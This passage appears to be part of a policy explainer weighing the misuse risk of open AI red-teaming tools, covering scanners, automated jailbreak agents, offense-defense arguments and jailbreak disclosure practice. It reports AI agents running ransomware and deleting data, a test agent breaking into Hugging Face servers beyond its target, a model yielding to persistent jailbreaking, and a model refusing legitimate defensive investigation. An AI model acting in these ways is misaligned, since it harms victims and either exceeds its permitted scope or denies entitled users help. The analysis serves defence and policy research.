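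## What can be misused in a published red-teaming tool, and has it happened?

A published red-teaming tool can contain the code that runs the loop, a library of attacks, a trained attacker, a list of harmful goals, transcripts of successful attacks, and the judge. Each would help a misuser in a different way. The risk from publishing any of them depends on its marginal uplift, which is what a misuser gains beyond what was already available.

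Suppose the toy shop publishes everything from its tests, and a prankster wants the staff discount code of a nearby bookshop. The loop's code would work on the bookshop's assistant with few changes. The prankster could try attacks from the library, and the transcripts would show which messages had worked on a similar assistant. The list of goals would be almost no help, because the prankster already has a goal.

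The transcripts would also reveal the toy shop's code word, "marmalade." The shop can quickly change it, making the old one useless. But if a transcript contains accurate instructions for making a poison, they remain dangerous even after the developer fixes the model that wrote them.

| Part | What a misuser gains | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the loop | Less programming, and many more attempts per person | Slowly, because it can run against new targets |
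| Attack library | Attacks to try without inventing any | Each attack may stop working when developers respond to it |
| Trained attacker | New attacks that suit the target | Probably more slowly than a fixed library |
| List of goals | Little, unless it suggests a harm the misuser hadn't considered | Hardly at all |
| Transcripts | Messages that worked, and the harmful answers | The messages age like other attacks, but the answers may not |
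| Judge | Less reading to find the successes | Slowly, though it may misread a new model's replies |

The last column is based mostly on reasoning, not measurement, though there is some evidence about attacks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Google is less optimistic and says such fixes take long-term effort.

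Old attacks may also be useful in combination. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide variety of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. These jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public. A library of attacks can therefore remain partly useful after developers have blocked many of its entries. An attack that works on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model will keep working, because the developer can't update the copy.

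A trained attacker model can write new messages when old ones fail, but its attacks follow patterns that developers can train other models to resist. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol resists most attacks of a type that GPT-Red had used very successfully against GPT-5.1. OpenAI never released GPT-Red, so this example doesn't show what would happen if people who wanted to misuse it had a copy and kept training it.

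A judge is probably less useful to a misuser than to a tester, because many judges check for compliance and not for accuracy.

### Four open tools

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a program that sends a model prompts designed to make it fail and checks the replies with detectors. The program has more than 190 tests for jailbreaks, data leaks, misinformation and other weaknesses. According to the project's website, NVIDIA's *garak*, the aim is to lift the "LLM security poverty line," presumably by helping organizations that can't afford a red team.

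Microsoft describes *PyRIT* as a toolkit that combines automated scans, conversations that adapt to the target, and human-led testing. The company's AI red team built it with outside contributors. It now includes a graphical interface, a scanner and a programming framework.

Promptfoo tests AI applications while developers are building them. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it and that 130,000 were active each month. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was buying Promptfoo. Both OpenAI and the founders promised to continue the open-source project. By November, *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) listed Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

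Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard)* runs jailbreak tests and scans agents and the systems they run on. According to Agent Security Index, the project warns that its web platform has no authentication and shouldn't be open to the public. A stranger who found an exposed copy might be able to run tests from it.

| Tool | Owner | Main use | License | Version in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
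| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning models and applications for weaknesses | Apache 2.0 | 0.18.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Building and running tests, including conversations | MIT | 1.2.1 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Testing applications during development | MIT | 0.125.1 |
| A.I.G. | Tencent | Testing models, agents and their infrastructure | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9 |

All four projects were active in November 2026. Their licenses let anyone use and alter the code, so someone who wanted to misuse a tool could remove a safeguard from their copy.

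### One operator, 674 attacks

Users of such a toolkit need the skill to choose attacks, write code to combine them and interpret the results. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that does most of this. They work at Dreadnode, a security company, and Dheekonda helped create PyRIT.

One operator told the agent in plain language what to test, and the agent chose the attacks, ran them, scored the replies and organized the results. In about three hours, without writing any code, the operator ran 674 attacks covering 68 goals on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Scout. The attacks included 7,727 separate tries, or about 43 a minute.

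Dheekonda and colleagues say this cuts weeks of work to hours, but they didn't time people doing the same job or compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They also expect a full assessment to take days. The run is good evidence that one person can now launch hundreds of attacks in an afternoon, but it doesn't reliably show how much labor was saved.

The reported success rate of 85% is also too high. It comes from dividing 573 "findings" by 674 attacks, but the same table lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. That leaves 152 findings that were neither full nor partial jailbreaks. Exactly 152 findings had the lowest severity rating, so the 85% probably counts refusals that the judge gave a low but nonzero score. Full jailbreaks made up 59.5% of attacks, and even that figure depends on an automated judge, which was the same model as the attacker.

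Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* notes that Llama Scout dates from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models. Dheekonda told the site that the agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because the model running it judged the operator's goal harmful. Someone misusing the tool may therefore have to get past two models' safeguards, although Dreadnode avoided the problem in this study through its choice of attacker model.

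Dheekonda argues that the attack techniques were already public, so only access and scale change. On that view, the marginal uplift comes mostly from the agent and its loop, and very little from the library. He acknowledges that people now need less scripting skill to combine attacks.

Besides the agent, Dreadnode published the framework and a set of 80 goals, and it printed some of the target's harmful replies word for word in its paper. Dheekonda confirmed that he had not coordinated this with Meta beforehand.

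### The record of conventional hacking tools

Penetration testing means breaking into a computer system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Its tools have a documented record of misuse. In *From Defense to Offense*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, Hilt and Zahravi describe how criminals and state-backed hackers take such tools from public code repositories and either use them unchanged or adapt them into their own.

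The hacking group APT41 used a red-teaming tool called GC2 to communicate with infected computers through Google Sheets and Google Drive.

NVIDIA compares its garak tool to Metasploit, a well-known penetration-testing tool. The comparison is imperfect because a successful jailbreak gives a criminal only a reply, which may be wrong and still has to be put to use, while a successful break-in gives access to a victim's computer. Prompt injection is closer to a break-in, since an attack on an email assistant can directly cause it to send someone's private data to an outsider.

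### Hacking agents

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that AI agents are harder to predict than older hacking tools, have effects that are harder to limit, and can be used by people with much less skill. The older tool Metasploit also made attacks available to more people, but it offered a fixed set and the operator chose the target.

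Security companies reported several attacks by such agents in 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. The agent entered through a known flaw in a server used to build AI applications, then attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted databases and left a ransom note.

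Clark's best evidence that a model was in control is how it handled mistakes. After one failed login, it identified the cause and sent a working 15-line correction 31 seconds later. Its code also contained comments explaining why it had chosen each target, which people rarely write in throwaway commands. The agent didn't save the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data by paying.

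Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions and doesn't know where it got the database password. It also couldn't tell whether the Bitcoin address in the note belonged to the operator or was one the model reproduced from programming documentation, where it is a standard example. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, thinks an unskilled person was still directing the model. Both accounts could be right if someone chose the aim and left the agent to carry it out.

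In another case, the security company Hunt.io found hundreds of files on a server that hackers had left open while attacking Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The Record reports that the files included logs from Hermes, an open-source AI agent. Hunt.io concluded that Hermes "largely" drove the attack, according to Security Affairs' *Thailand’s Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*. Nobody has established how the hackers first got in.

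Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an attack in Taiwan that used Hermes together with OpenClaw, another open-source agent. The attack reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed it on August 13, 2026, without publicly blaming a particular state. The claim that the attack's autonomy was unprecedented comes from an executive at Dream Security, a security company.

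People directed other attacks more closely. Gambit Security reported in April 2026 that one person had used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government organizations. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizen records, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. HEAL Security, citing Bloomberg, says Claude refused at first but complied after repeated persuasion.

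These agents mostly seem to speed up familiar kinds of attack. Clark found nothing new in JADEPUFFER's individual techniques. Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that people who misuse language models rarely do so for novel attacks.

### Jailbreaks used by criminals and an armed group

The Mexican case involved both hacking and a jailbreak. Other reports show criminals using jailbroken models for fraud or selling access to them. Trend Micro described a Russian-speaking fraudster who worked mostly by hand from 2021 to 2025, then began using a jailbroken Gemini. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) reports that he used it to distribute malware and run a Telegram channel with more than 17,000 followers, among other things.

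Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers ranged widely in skill and easily got past the models' safeguards. Google describes a criminal service, Xanthorox, that claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones, so its customers could use a jailbreak without knowing how to make one.

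Advertisements for jailbreaks are weaker evidence because sellers have a reason to exaggerate. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) found criminals discussing alleged jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within a week of their release on June 9. These discussions show demand for jailbreaks, but not that the jailbreaks worked.

The most serious reports concern Boko Haram, an armed group in northeastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a study in July 2026 based on 57 interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the former members described using chatbots to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and help design explosive devices. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards."

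The methods the members described included jailbreaks, deceptive requests and multiple accounts, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). ASIS International adds that one faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, received advice on getting past the platforms' restrictions. This is evidence of organized training, but it relies on what the members themselves said.

### Has anyone misused a model red-teaming tool?

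None of these accounts attributes an attack to garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo, A.I.G. or the Dreadnode agent. In the nearest case, a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built an automated testing platform on jailbroken models, according to The University of Hong Kong's *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude to Turn into an AI-Powered Penetration Testing Platform* (2026), which cites the security company Cato. But that platform looks for weaknesses in computer systems rather than in language models, and the jailbreaks were a means of building it. The Thai and Taiwanese attacks aren't examples of a misused red-teaming tool either, because Hermes and OpenClaw are general-purpose agents.

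Such misuse could be rare because red-teaming tools try many goals and produce organized reports, while a criminal may need only one jailbreak for one purpose. The Mexican attacker got past Claude's refusals by persistence, and others can buy access to a model that someone else has jailbroken. Someone could also ask an ordinary reasoning model to act as the attacker model, as Hagendorff and colleagues did.

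Misuse would also be hard to observe. An AI company sees the messages that reach its model, but often not the program that wrote them. Someone could copy a single attack from a public library and paste it into a chatbot without installing the tool. If they run an open-weight model on their computer, the model's developer doesn't see the messages either.

The company might recognize a well-known attack, but the sender could be a customer testing a product. Promptfoo has 130,000 monthly users, so most such messages are probably legitimate. Help Net Security notes that red-teaming agents' activity "closely resembles" that of attackers' agents and that methods for detecting it are underdeveloped.

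A red-teaming tool may also leave no trace in the harm it helps cause. Investigators can find a conventional hacking program on a victim's computer, but a fraudulent email doesn't show how its author jailbroke the model that wrote it. Talos and Hunt.io learned as much as they did because the hackers had left their own files exposed. People who misuse these tools more carefully would be less likely to appear in the public record.

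## Does open publication help defenders more than attackers?

Nobody knows how often people misuse published red-teaming tools, so researchers have had to reason about whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for doing this. The paper responded to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the text-generating model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Researchers who favored publishing such models borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that malicious actors would build their own anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy was poor protection.

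Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments carry over to AI. Their framework covers only whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces misuse. Publication has other benefits, such as scientific progress, which could justify it even if misuse rises somewhat.

### What determines who gains

How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have discovered the knowledge or got it from one another anyway, and partly on whether they can use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a publication but couldn't have produced it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." If the toy shop publishes its testing program, an expert who could have written it saves a few days, and someone who can't install software gains nothing.

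Defenders also gain more from publication when they learn something new that they can use. Their benefit depends too on whether the weakness has a fix and how easily that fix reaches everyone who needs it.

A simplified example combines these factors. Suppose many shops run assistants with the same weakness. Without publication, m attackers know how to exploit it, and each of them attacks every shop successfully. Publication adds n attackers, but it also leads a share a of the shops to repair their assistants completely. The number of successful attacks falls only if:

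(m + n) × (1 − a) < m

This is the same as a > n / (m + n). If two attackers already know the weakness and publication adds two more, over half the shops must make the repair for publication to do more good than harm. If it adds eight, over 80% must make the repair.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing, or that their paper adds little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude both arguments, since a whole field could use them to publish everything. They think researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

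### Why software norms may not carry over

People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. This often helps defenders because a programmer can fix the flaw with a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. It can also help because attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though publishing such flaws was normal in his own field, computer security.

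Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often as hard to prevent as the exploitation of flaws in physical locks, because it takes advantage of social habits. For example, criminals have used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognize one another by voice, a habit that no software update can change. A program that detects synthetic speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

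Red-teaming tools have features of both categories. As with ordinary software, they look for weaknesses in a product that its owner can change. But CSET points out that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes these models, so their weaknesses can be easy to exploit but hard to identify precisely. If a jailbreak produces a convincing scam, the damage also occurs in the social world that worried Shevlane and Dafoe.

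British agencies have nevertheless welcomed some ideas from software security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI see promise in programs that invite the public to report jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The agencies left open how developers should fix the weaknesses and how to judge their severity without knowing where the model will be used.

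### Applying the factors to red-teaming tools

Many attackers could manage without a published tool, because an ordinary reasoning model with detailed instructions can act as the attacker model, as Hagendorff and colleagues found. The largest defenders don't need one either; OpenAI, for example, has GPT-Red. Publication therefore matters most to those with moderate skill and money, such as a toy shop, a university researcher or a fraudster who can run a program but not write one.

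A fraudster can stop after one successful attack, while the shop has to check what the judge flagged, find the cause, change the assistant and test it again. But the shop knows its own system prompt, can read its logs and can run thousands of tests without anyone blocking its account.

Retraining or filtering a hosted model fixes it for every user at once, so *a* in the example above would be close to 1. A fix to an open-weight model doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer also can't monitor how people use them.

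A jailbreak tool is nearly useless to someone running their own copy of an open-weight model, because they can remove the model's refusals instead. Jailbreaks matter more to a business that offers the model to customers. If the toy shop builds its assistant on a downloaded model, a prankster can't alter the shop's copy, so they need a jailbreak. If they find one that works, the shop has to install a newer version of the model or add its own filter.

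Prompt injection is harder to fix in either kind of model. The NCSC suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy," meaning a program that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority. The Record quotes the agency as calling the danger a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove. The shop can still limit the damage, for example by requiring a person to approve refunds. News of an attack helps defenders if it prompts such changes, but it mostly helps attackers if businesses leave their agents as they were.

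### The case for openness

Without public tools, outsiders would largely have to take developers' word for how safe their models are. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* objects that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and have no obligation to publish the results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that companies grade the severity of the jailbreaks people report to them, often by unpublished rules. Companies have a reason to grade low, because admitting a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. A university with a public tool can test a company's claims without asking to see the company's own tests.

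Openness also lets researchers catch one another's mistakes. The HarmBench team released its classifier and human-labeled replies, so Gao could measure how often the classifier was wrong. Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, which staff at the security company Endgame wrote in the week after the GPT-2 announcement, argues that researchers can easily cherry-pick good results and that sharing code and models makes this harder to hide.

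Small organizations also benefit, because a free tool may be the only way they can afford red-teaming. Happe and colleagues worry about misuse but accept that AI agents could bring security testing to organizations that currently have none.

Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) argue in *AVISE* that if researchers stopped publishing tools like theirs, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. Their open-source framework for security testing includes a test that puts 25 scripted conversations to a model, with or without an attacker model to adapt the messages. They ran it on nine open-weight models and checked the replies by hand. The fixed script produced 19 harmful replies in 225 conversations, while the adapting attacker produced 108. A developer who had only the script would have thought the models much safer than they were.

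This argument meets Shevlane and Dafoe's standard, because it concerns what the whole field should do. But the prediction is too strong, because large developers would keep building private tools, as OpenAI has done. The defenders without good tools would be small companies and independent researchers. Anyone who downloads the code can also get the improvement from 19 to 108.

Lempinen and colleagues recommend reducing misuse through coordinated disclosure, which lets a developer fix a weakness before the public learns of it. This would do little to help people already running downloaded copies of the nine models in their demonstration.

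Endgame, which later became part of Elastic, tried to publish in ways that favored defenders. For example, it released a program that learned to alter malware to evade AI-based detectors, along with the best defense it knew. The detector under attack resembled commercial products without copying any of them, and criminals had easier ways to get past those products. These are good reasons to publish by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria.

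Elastic's post also concedes that this approach has limits. Convincing fake text and images exploit human perception, and there will always be "unpatched" people who are new to the internet. According to the post, governments could rebuild GPT-2, but "every script kiddie" (an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools) probably shouldn't have it. This concern is about people in the Goldilocks zone, although the post doesn't use that term.

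Restrictions can also leave defenders without help when they urgently need it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent under test broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Happe and colleagues, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate, but Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

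### The case for restraint

Publishing a test lets others reproduce its results, but it can also make later results misleading. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that developers can train their models on public prompts and tune them to satisfy a public judge.

The main argument for restraint is about misuse. Happe and colleagues argue that AI hacking agents are "indeterminate," or impossible to pin down in advance, in three respects:

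- **Behavior:** an agent may act differently each time, and its stated reasons may not explain what it did. Users can also replace the model inside it. One agent that two of the authors had built became 16 to 25 times more successful with newer models, and the maker of such a tool has no say in an upgrade of this kind.
- **Impact:** an older tool might exploit one flaw in one product, so its author could warn the product's maker before publishing. An agent pursues whatever goal its user sets, so its author can't know whom to warn. It may also attack something its user never intended, as the agent that broke into Hugging Face did.
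- **Users:** hacking used to take years of training, during which people also learned the profession's ethics. Agents let beginners skip both.

Earlier tools had unpredictable behavior, impact or users, but not all three. Metasploit, for example, had many more possible users, but the limits on what it could do compensated for this. Happe and colleagues argue that such compensation fails when all three become unpredictable together.

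Happe and colleagues also think the effort needed to attack has fallen faster than the effort needed to defend. Their example is cURL, a free networking program that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. AI then made reports easy to write, and the share of valid reports fell from a long-term rate of 15% to 5% in 2025. Each false report took seconds to generate and could take an expert hours to check, so the project stopped paying in early 2026. They conclude that attackers benefit more in the short term, although defenders may catch up eventually.

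### How much of this applies to tools that test models

A red-teaming loop becomes stronger when someone plugs in a better attacker model, so a program that seems harmless when it is published may become harmful later.

The point about impact applies less, because most jailbreak tests produce only text. Tests on agents are an exception, as when GPT-Red got the vending machine agent Vendy to cancel another customer's order. The difficulty of warning people applies in both cases. Lempinen and colleagues could notify the makers of the nine models they tested, but not the makers of every model their framework may later be used against.

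More people can now use red-teaming tools too, because they no longer need to write code to run hundreds of attacks, as Dreadnode's test showed.

The claim about the short-term balance is the least certain to apply beyond hacking, and even for hacking the evidence is mixed. Happe and colleagues themselves report that AI-assisted bug reports to cURL later became good enough to take up hours of the maintainers' time each day. Mozilla, which used an Anthropic model to look for flaws in Firefox, fixed 423 security problems in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

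Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested this directly by having AI agents both exploit and repair the same software flaws. On 209 publicly known flaws, the results were:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Two of the models scored higher at attack than at repair, and the third scored higher at repair by a margin small enough to be chance. In five other software environments whose flaws had no public solutions, average attack scores were higher than repair scores in three and lower in two.

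Some repairs also did not last. In 92 of 524 checks (18%), another attack worked after the defender had blocked the first. In a separate contest, the attacker could read each repair before trying again, and won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure overstates the attacker's skill, because Heldt and colleagues also counted a round as a win for the attacker if the repair broke the software.

These results concern software flaws, not jailbreaks, but they show why the earlier calculation is optimistic. It was based on the assumption that a repair stops every attacker, and a repair that stops only the published attack would help defenders less.

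### When another model will do

A jailbreak tool adds little if a misuser can get the same help from a model that doesn't need jailbreaking. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) measured how easily that might happen. In September 2026, their team at Scale AI sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The prompts covered eight types of attack and used 20 tactics to get the models to cooperate. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

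The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the best two below 1%. Oathout and colleagues conclude that when a closed model refuses an innocent security question, the developer loses help, while an attacker will use a more permissive model.

The exact percentages depend on the judge, and Scale AI's clients include leading AI companies. Each test was a single message, so the closed models might do worse in a long conversation. But 44% probably understates what an open-weight model can provide, because the testers didn't remove its safeguards. When AISI tested two open-weight models on cyber tasks in mid-2026, safeguards did little to prevent misuse. Someone who wants ordinary malicious code therefore has little need for a tool that jailbreaks Claude or GPT.

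The worry remains for tasks that only the strongest closed models can do. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Someone who jailbreaks a leading closed model for misuse gains those months of progress, and Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks only slightly reduced the performance of Opus 4.6. AISI also cautioned that open-weight models may take longer to match the large improvements of April 2026.

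A comparison with other models can therefore go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls a model's added risk minimal if it only repeats what is already cheap and available. It also warns that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow, and that few evaluations make such comparisons systematically. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond closed ones. Both papers are about releasing models, but red-teaming tools raise the same problem. A tool that adds little risk against today's chatbots may add more when the next closed model is much more capable.

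Shevlane and Dafoe's rule also counts against Dheekonda's defense of Dreadnode's agent, which relied partly on its attack techniques already being public. If every author reasons this way, each release may add little while all of them together add a great deal. It is less clear whether the rule also forbids pointing to permissive open-weight models, since the people who publish red-teaming tools mostly don't control whether those models are released.

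Permissive models are least useful as a substitute when the target is a deployed agent. A prankster who wants the toy shop's discount code, "marmalade," can't get it from an open-weight model, because only the shop's assistant has been told the code. Similarly, someone who attacks an email assistant wants its access to a user's private messages, which no other model has. A permissive model may also make a published tool more useful, by serving as an attacker that doesn't refuse.

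The shop also has the most to gain from a public tool here. The developer of the underlying model can't decide what the shop's assistant knows or is allowed to do, so each business has to test and repair its own agent. None of these studies measured what share of businesses do so after a tool comes out, although in the earlier calculation that share determines whether publication reduces attacks.

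## How do researchers and companies decide what to release and report?

People who build red-teaming tools mostly decide for themselves which parts to publish, whom to tell first about the weaknesses they find, and how long to wait before telling everyone else. These choices were different for GPT-Red, ADVERSA, AutoRedTeamer and Petri.

### Four release decisions

| System | Published | Withheld | Notice to developers | Reason given |
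|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | An account of its training, test results and a sample attack | The model | OpenAI reported the flaws in the vending machine agent | To keep its abilities away from attackers |
| ADVERSA | Code, logs, judges' reasoning and, according to the paper, the trained attacker | Successful prompts and two of the five goals | None | Exact prompts would help misusers more than researchers |
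| AutoRedTeamer | The method, the instructions for its modules and sample code | Nothing specified | All weaknesses reported before publication | To allow research while reducing misuse |
| Petri | The whole tool | Nothing specified | None described | To give all developers usable tests |

OpenAI kept GPT-Red separate from its products because training had deliberately given the model malicious capabilities. A detailed description could still help someone build a similar attacker. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* quotes Chris Choquette-Choo, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that building one is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do." He is probably right about a lone fraudster, given how much computing GPT-Red's training took, but a government or a rival company could afford it.

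Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact wording of ADVERSA's successful prompts but offers the full material to researchers who ask. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received no warning, because the prompts used general approaches that were already public and the test found no new technical flaw. The companies might still have wanted to know, since three of the four jailbreaks worked on the first message.

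The paper also lists its trained attacker among its releases. Anyone with that model can use it to write replacements for the missing prompts, so withholding them offers limited protection. OpenAI withheld its own trained attacker, GPT-Red. ADVERSA's attacker is much weaker and tended to drift from its goal in long conversations, so releasing it probably adds less risk than releasing GPT-Red would.

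Zhou and colleagues, who built AutoRedTeamer, told the affected developers about every weakness before publishing. They don't say how much notice they gave. A warning lets developers block the attacks already found. It helps less against future ones, and AutoRedTeamer can add attacks to its library by reading new research.

Anthropic had less reason to worry about misuse of Petri. Many of the tool's tests check for conduct such as flattery or deception, and a criminal gains little from learning that a chatbot flatters people. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that the tool would be independent of any AI developer and others would see its results as neutral. Anthropic's own models had done well in Petri's rankings, which made the conflict of interest obvious.

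### What 54 research teams reported

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined how researchers decided what to release and report in 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each of which introduced an AI agent that attacks computer systems. The makers of these agents had to decide what to release, as red-teaming researchers do, although the agents aren't tools for testing language models.

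| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions to protect the experiment | 49 | 91% |
| The possibility of misuse | 31 | 57% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Published code | 21 | 39% |
| Attack prompts, but not the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 4 | 7% |

A measure counted as concrete if the researchers disclosed a flaw to the company affected, restricted access, or gave defenders advice specific to AI agents. Including general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, raises the total to 18 papers, or 33%. (The study prints 17 in one place, but its percentage and its other counts give 18.)

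Of the 54 papers, 27 released code or prompts that an attacker could use directly. Misuse was discussed in 19 of these, compared with 12 of the 27 that released neither. Only four papers in each group had a concrete measure. Researchers who discussed misuse were therefore no less likely to release their work, and some may have discussed it because they were releasing it.

Nine papers described getting around a model's safeguards so that it would carry out attacks, and none reported telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito trace this practice back to two of the earliest papers in the set, one of which they wrote. They think researchers have come to regard such bypasses as a byproduct rather than a finding worth reporting. For three papers, researchers did contact developers, but about dangerous capabilities they had observed.

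Happe and Cito counted only the precautions that researchers wrote down, so they may have missed some that went unmentioned. They also did a much more generous count, which treated all unreleased code as a deliberate precaution and included general advice. Even by that count, 16 of the 54 papers had no measure against misuse.

Six major security conferences had ethics requirements for 2026, and all reserved the right to reject papers that didn't comply. Happe and Cito doubt that this will change much, because researchers can meet most of the requirements by describing possible harms. USENIX Security, for example, requires measures to reduce harm but will accept a list of the risks that remain. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask explicitly about release conditions and advice for defenders. They also want researchers to consider how better models could make a published agent more dangerous,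 which only two of the 54 papers did.

Happe and colleagues suggest borrowing from biology, where researchers have developed ways to oversee work that could contribute to weapons. Before developers publish a new hacking model, a review board could assess how it might spread and be misused.

### Why jailbreaks are hard to disclose

Under coordinated disclosure, researchers have traditionally given software companies a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it, so no single company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between since 1988. It receives reports, works with the companies affected and publishes advisories once fixes are available.

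Suppose a student finds a message that makes the toy shop's assistant reveal its discount code. She tells the shop, which changes the code that afternoon. But the message also works on a bookshop's assistant, which runs on the same model, and on models from two other developers. The student now has to tell the bookshop and all three developers. Each may need a different amount of time to fix the problem, and if one announces it early, the others will be exposed.

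It may also be unclear when a jailbreak is fixed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that no model is likely ever to be fully resistant. A developer can train a filter to recognize a jailbreak, but it may miss variations and block legitimate requests. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

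### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever programs they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that had produced detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

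Google pays up to $20,000 for some flaws in its AI products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections. Google's reason is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts," and it encourages people to report them through tools inside its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could label a reply as unsafe but could not explain the method that produced it, and nobody acknowledged their report.

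Google's argument is somewhat persuasive as a case against paying for individual jailbreaks, because blocking one may leave the underlying weakness in place. It is a weaker argument against staffing an inbox where researchers can describe what they found.

Anthropic has several routes with very different terms:

| Route | What it covers | Payment | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
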